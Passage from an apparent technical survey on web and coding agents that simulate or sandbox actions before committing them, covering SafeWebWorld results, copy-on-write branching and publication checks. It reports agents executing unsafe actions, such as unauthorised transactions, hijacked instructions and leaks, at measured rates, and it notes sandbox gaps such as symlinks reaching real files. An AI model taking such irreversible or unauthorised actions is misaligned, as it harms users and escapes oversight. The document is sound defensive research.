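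Better predictions didn't help the agent much in choosing actions. On MiniWoB++, a benchmark of small web tasks, it solved 64.3% of the tasks without looking ahead and between 64.8% and 67.5% with WebWorld's predictions. The standard error of the 64.3% figure is about 2 points, so even the largest gain could be chance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that simulators are more valuable for producing training data than for choosing actions. Training on simulated runs raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena.

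*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) reports larger gains on WebShop, a simulated shop. Using seven model calls per step, lookahead raised GPT-4o's success rate from 19.0% to 26.5% and that of a Qwen3 agent from 14.5% to 25.5%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends simulation to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and desktop systems, and reports better predictions than frontier models. When Yu and colleagues used this simulator in their coding system TomasuLLM, its predictions matched 65% of the real tool results. *Seer* (2026), a research agent, also uses WebDreamer's basic pattern of comparing predicted outcomes and executing only the selected action.

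These scores cover actions in general, and there are reasons to expect worse predictions for irreversible ones. Xiao and colleagues collected much of their data with programs that clicked on random elements of real websites, and Gu and colleagues trained their own simulator on similar data. A program without an account or a payment card rarely reaches an order confirmation, so the training data probably contains few of them. Xiao and colleagues also found that WebWorld tends to predict the agent's intended outcome, so it is likely to predict a correct order when the agent clicks "Place Order".

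### How a plausible prediction omits the decisive detail

SafeWebWorld, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether predictions contain the information an agent needs to decide safely. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software update from an unverified source. A simulator might predict that the update will install successfully, which is plausible and may be true but leaves out the reason not to install it.

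Such omissions are likely because both 2024 agents used descriptions of simulated outcomes that focus on what an action changes. The source of the update is unverified both before and after the click, so it isn't a change. In the shopping example, express delivery is already selected when the agent clicks "Place Order", so a description of the changes could easily mention only the confirmation page.

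For each test case, the model receives the user's goal, a written security policy, the current page and a proposed action. It must predict the outcome, state the decisive evidence and choose one of three decisions:

- EXECUTE, if the policy permits the action.
- ASK, if the user's intent, authority or the scope of the request needs clarifying.
- BLOCK, if the policy prohibits the action.

The 3,000 test cases consist of 600 to execute, 409 to ask about and 1,991 to block. They cover ordinary safe actions as well as hijacked instructions, unauthorised transactions, malicious downloads, phishing and leaks of private data.

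People judged 3,000 predictions, 300 from each of ten open models, and found 86.1% plausible. In the unsafe cases among these, the evidence the models gave contained only 23% to 38% of the words in the reference evidence. This measure is crude because it penalizes correct paraphrases, but it suggests that plausible predictions often omit the deciding fact.

The next table shows results on the same 300 cases. An action counts as unsafe if the right decision was ASK or BLOCK.

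| Model | Unsafe actions executed | ASK cases recognised | BLOCK cases recognised | Evidence recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 11.3% | 14.6% | 87.4% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.9% | 4.9% | 82.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.6% | 95.5% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 87.8% | 74.4% | 23.9% |

The models' prompts and settings differed, so this isn't a fair ranking. The large commercial models were poor at recognising when to ask, but this matters less during exploration, because a search shouldn't try an action whether the right response is ASK or BLOCK. If the two count as one class, GPT-5.6 held back 213 of the 240 unsafe actions, and its published averages imply that it allowed all 60 safe ones.

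A miss rate of 11% is still high for a search. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, five of them irreversible, it would mean roughly one missed irreversible action every two searches. Like several of the labelled datasets, SafeWebWorld tests whether an action is permitted, not whether it can be reversed, so EXECUTE can be the correct answer for an order the user has requested.

Training models to state the evidence didn't reliably improve their decisions. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on SafeWebWorld's examples, its recall of the evidence on the full test set rose from 23% to 88%, but the share of ASK cases it classified correctly fell from 74% to 0.5% because it blocked nearly all of them. Its internal scores still distinguished ASK cases from cases that should be blocked fairly well. On a separate development set, refitting the step that turns scores into decisions raised its average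 accuracy over the three classes by 29 points.

Hu and colleagues then combined the scores of two trained models and reached 96% on this measure, with no unsafe action executed. But on 30 sets of three matched cases, where the right answers were EXECUTE, ASK and BLOCK, the combined system got all three right in only 9% of the sets, compared with 73% for the untrained Llama model. Much of its high score may therefore come from patterns in how the benchmark was built.

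Hu and colleagues also found that a predicted outcome can't replace the original page for making decisions, and that providing a prediction alongside the page doesn't always help. A detector should therefore be given the current page and its warnings, whether or not it also gets a prediction.

### Running the action in a copy

When an action affects only files on the agent's own computer, the program can run it in a copy instead of having to predict the result. Copying a whole project for every branch would be slow, so *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses copy-on-write, which copies a file only when a branch changes it. Its file system, BranchFS, works in three stages.

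1. Fork: the program makes the original folder read-only and gives each branch a private layer, which is empty at first.
2. Explore: when a branch first changes a file, BranchFS copies the file into that branch's layer and changes the copy. When a branch deletes a file, BranchFS adds a marker, called a tombstone, that hides the original from that branch.
3. Commit or abort: a commit applies the branch's deletions and changed files to the original folder and invalidates the competing branches. An abort discards the layer.

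Suppose a coding agent is checking whether a project still needs the file "prices.csv". In one branch, it deletes the file and runs the project's tests. In another, it keeps the file and tries a different clean-up. If the tests fail without the file, the agent aborts the first branch, and the original is still in place. If they pass and the agent commits, the original is deleted, and the agent needs a backup to restore it. The check for irreversible harm therefore belongs just before the commit.

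Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing a megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. These delays are negligible compared with the time a model takes to choose an action. Wang and Zheng measured only speed, not how much branching improves an agent's work.

BranchFS isolates only files, not a running program's memory. Wang and Zheng have proposed an operating system extension that would cover processes, but they have not built it. The file isolation is also incomplete, because a link in a branch to an absolute path outside the folder leads to the real file, and a change made through it may be permanent. Among newer systems, *DeltaBox* (2026) can return both files and processes to an earlier state, and *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) clones an environment's processes, files, memory and network state together.

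### Publishing only validated effects

AOSpec and TomasuLLM use such copies to run tool calls before the main model issues them. Both need a rule for when to publish the result.

*AOSpec* describes a strict rule for publishing a copy. Each version of the file system has an identifier computed from its contents, and each copy records the version it started from. The program publishes a copy only if the main model has now requested exactly the same action with the same inputs and the copy started from the current version. Otherwise, it runs the action again from the current state. Even a change to an unrelated file makes a copy unusable. In replays of recorded runs, the system reduced total running time by 11.8% to 32.5% on average, depending on how fast the main model generated text.

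TomasuLLM tracks which files each call reads, so it can keep a copy when only unrelated files have changed. Before publishing, it makes four checks:

- The main agent has requested this action.
- Everything the action read is still current.
- The recorded result is intact, ignoring details such as running time.
- The program can still apply the recorded changes.

Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 of these decisions and found no result that the program had wrongly accepted, so the true rate of wrong acceptances is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. They also planted 20 hidden problems, such as a file that changed after the call had read it, and the system caught them all. TomasuLLM made coding agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast, and their success rate on 100 programming tasks was 41.7% with or without it.

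A tree search could use the same checks, except that the program would publish the branch the search had selected instead of waiting for a matching request. Checking that the files are still current would be useful because the user may edit one during the search. But making copies can be slow. In TomasuLLM, creating one took 0.08 seconds for a call that only read data and 3 to 5.5 seconds for a test that needed its own copy of the data. If a search ran 95 such tests one after another, making the copies would take about five to nine minutes.

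Neither system tries to isolate everything. AOSpec doesn't isolate effects outside the file system. TomasuLLM treats an action as a "speculation barrier" if its effects are irreversible or the program can't trace them, and runs it only when the main agent requests it. These barriers include network messages, service restarts and final submissions. The clean audit therefore doesn't show that sending an email as a trial is safe. TomasuLLM recognises these barriers partly from labels in a list of tools, so a wrong label could cause the same problem as in an allowlist.

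### Deleting a file and sending an email

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) gives a two-part test for whether a system can roll back an effect. Only that system can be able to change the place where the effect occurs, and it must be able to restore that place to its earlier state. Deleting "prices.csv" in a private branch passes the test. A payment doesn't, because the system can record it but can't get the money back.

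Isolation also fails for email, because the message ends up in someone else's mailbox. If five branches each send a version, the recipient gets five emails. Discarding four of the branches doesn't remove any of the emails, and may erase the agent's record of sending those four.

A more complete copy of the agent's computer doesn't help undo changes to other systems. *DeltaBox* keeps network connections working when it restores an earlier state, but it doesn't undo anything on the remote machine. For changes such as writes to a remote database, it recommends that the service provide transactions, that the program delay the output, or that a later action compensate for the change.

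An agent can still learn something from an email without sending it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent's proposed command in a container with the network switched off. The system records any attempt to connect, including the destination and the files the command read beforehand, before allowing or blocking the command. An agent could use this method to compare drafts and check the recipient, but not to find out how the recipient would reply or whether a bank would decline a payment. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing actions until a branch commits, but leave this to future work.

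The same command can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on where its effect occurs.

| Action | Can a local copy contain it? | What the search can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a file in the branched folder | yes | delete it in a branch and commit once |
| Delete a file in a shared online folder | no | predict the result, or use a test copy if the service has one |
| Send an email | no | compare drafts and send one |
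| Place an order or make a payment | no | compare predictions or quotes and pay once |

If a copy can't contain an action's effects, the agent can predict them instead, but it can't safely check an uncertain prediction by taking the action. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a system that predicts the output of machine-learning programs and uses its confidence to decide when to actually run one. That works for a program the agent can run in a copy. If the system is unsure what "Place Order" would do, the agent shouldn't click it to find out, but it can ask the user.

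A search must therefore still exclude emails, public posts, payments, orders, bookings and any command whose effects the program can't trace or contain. It must also exclude permanent changes to remote records, unless the service offers a test copy or a transaction that the agent can cancel. The search can try deleting the only copy of a file inside a branch, but it must not commit that branch.
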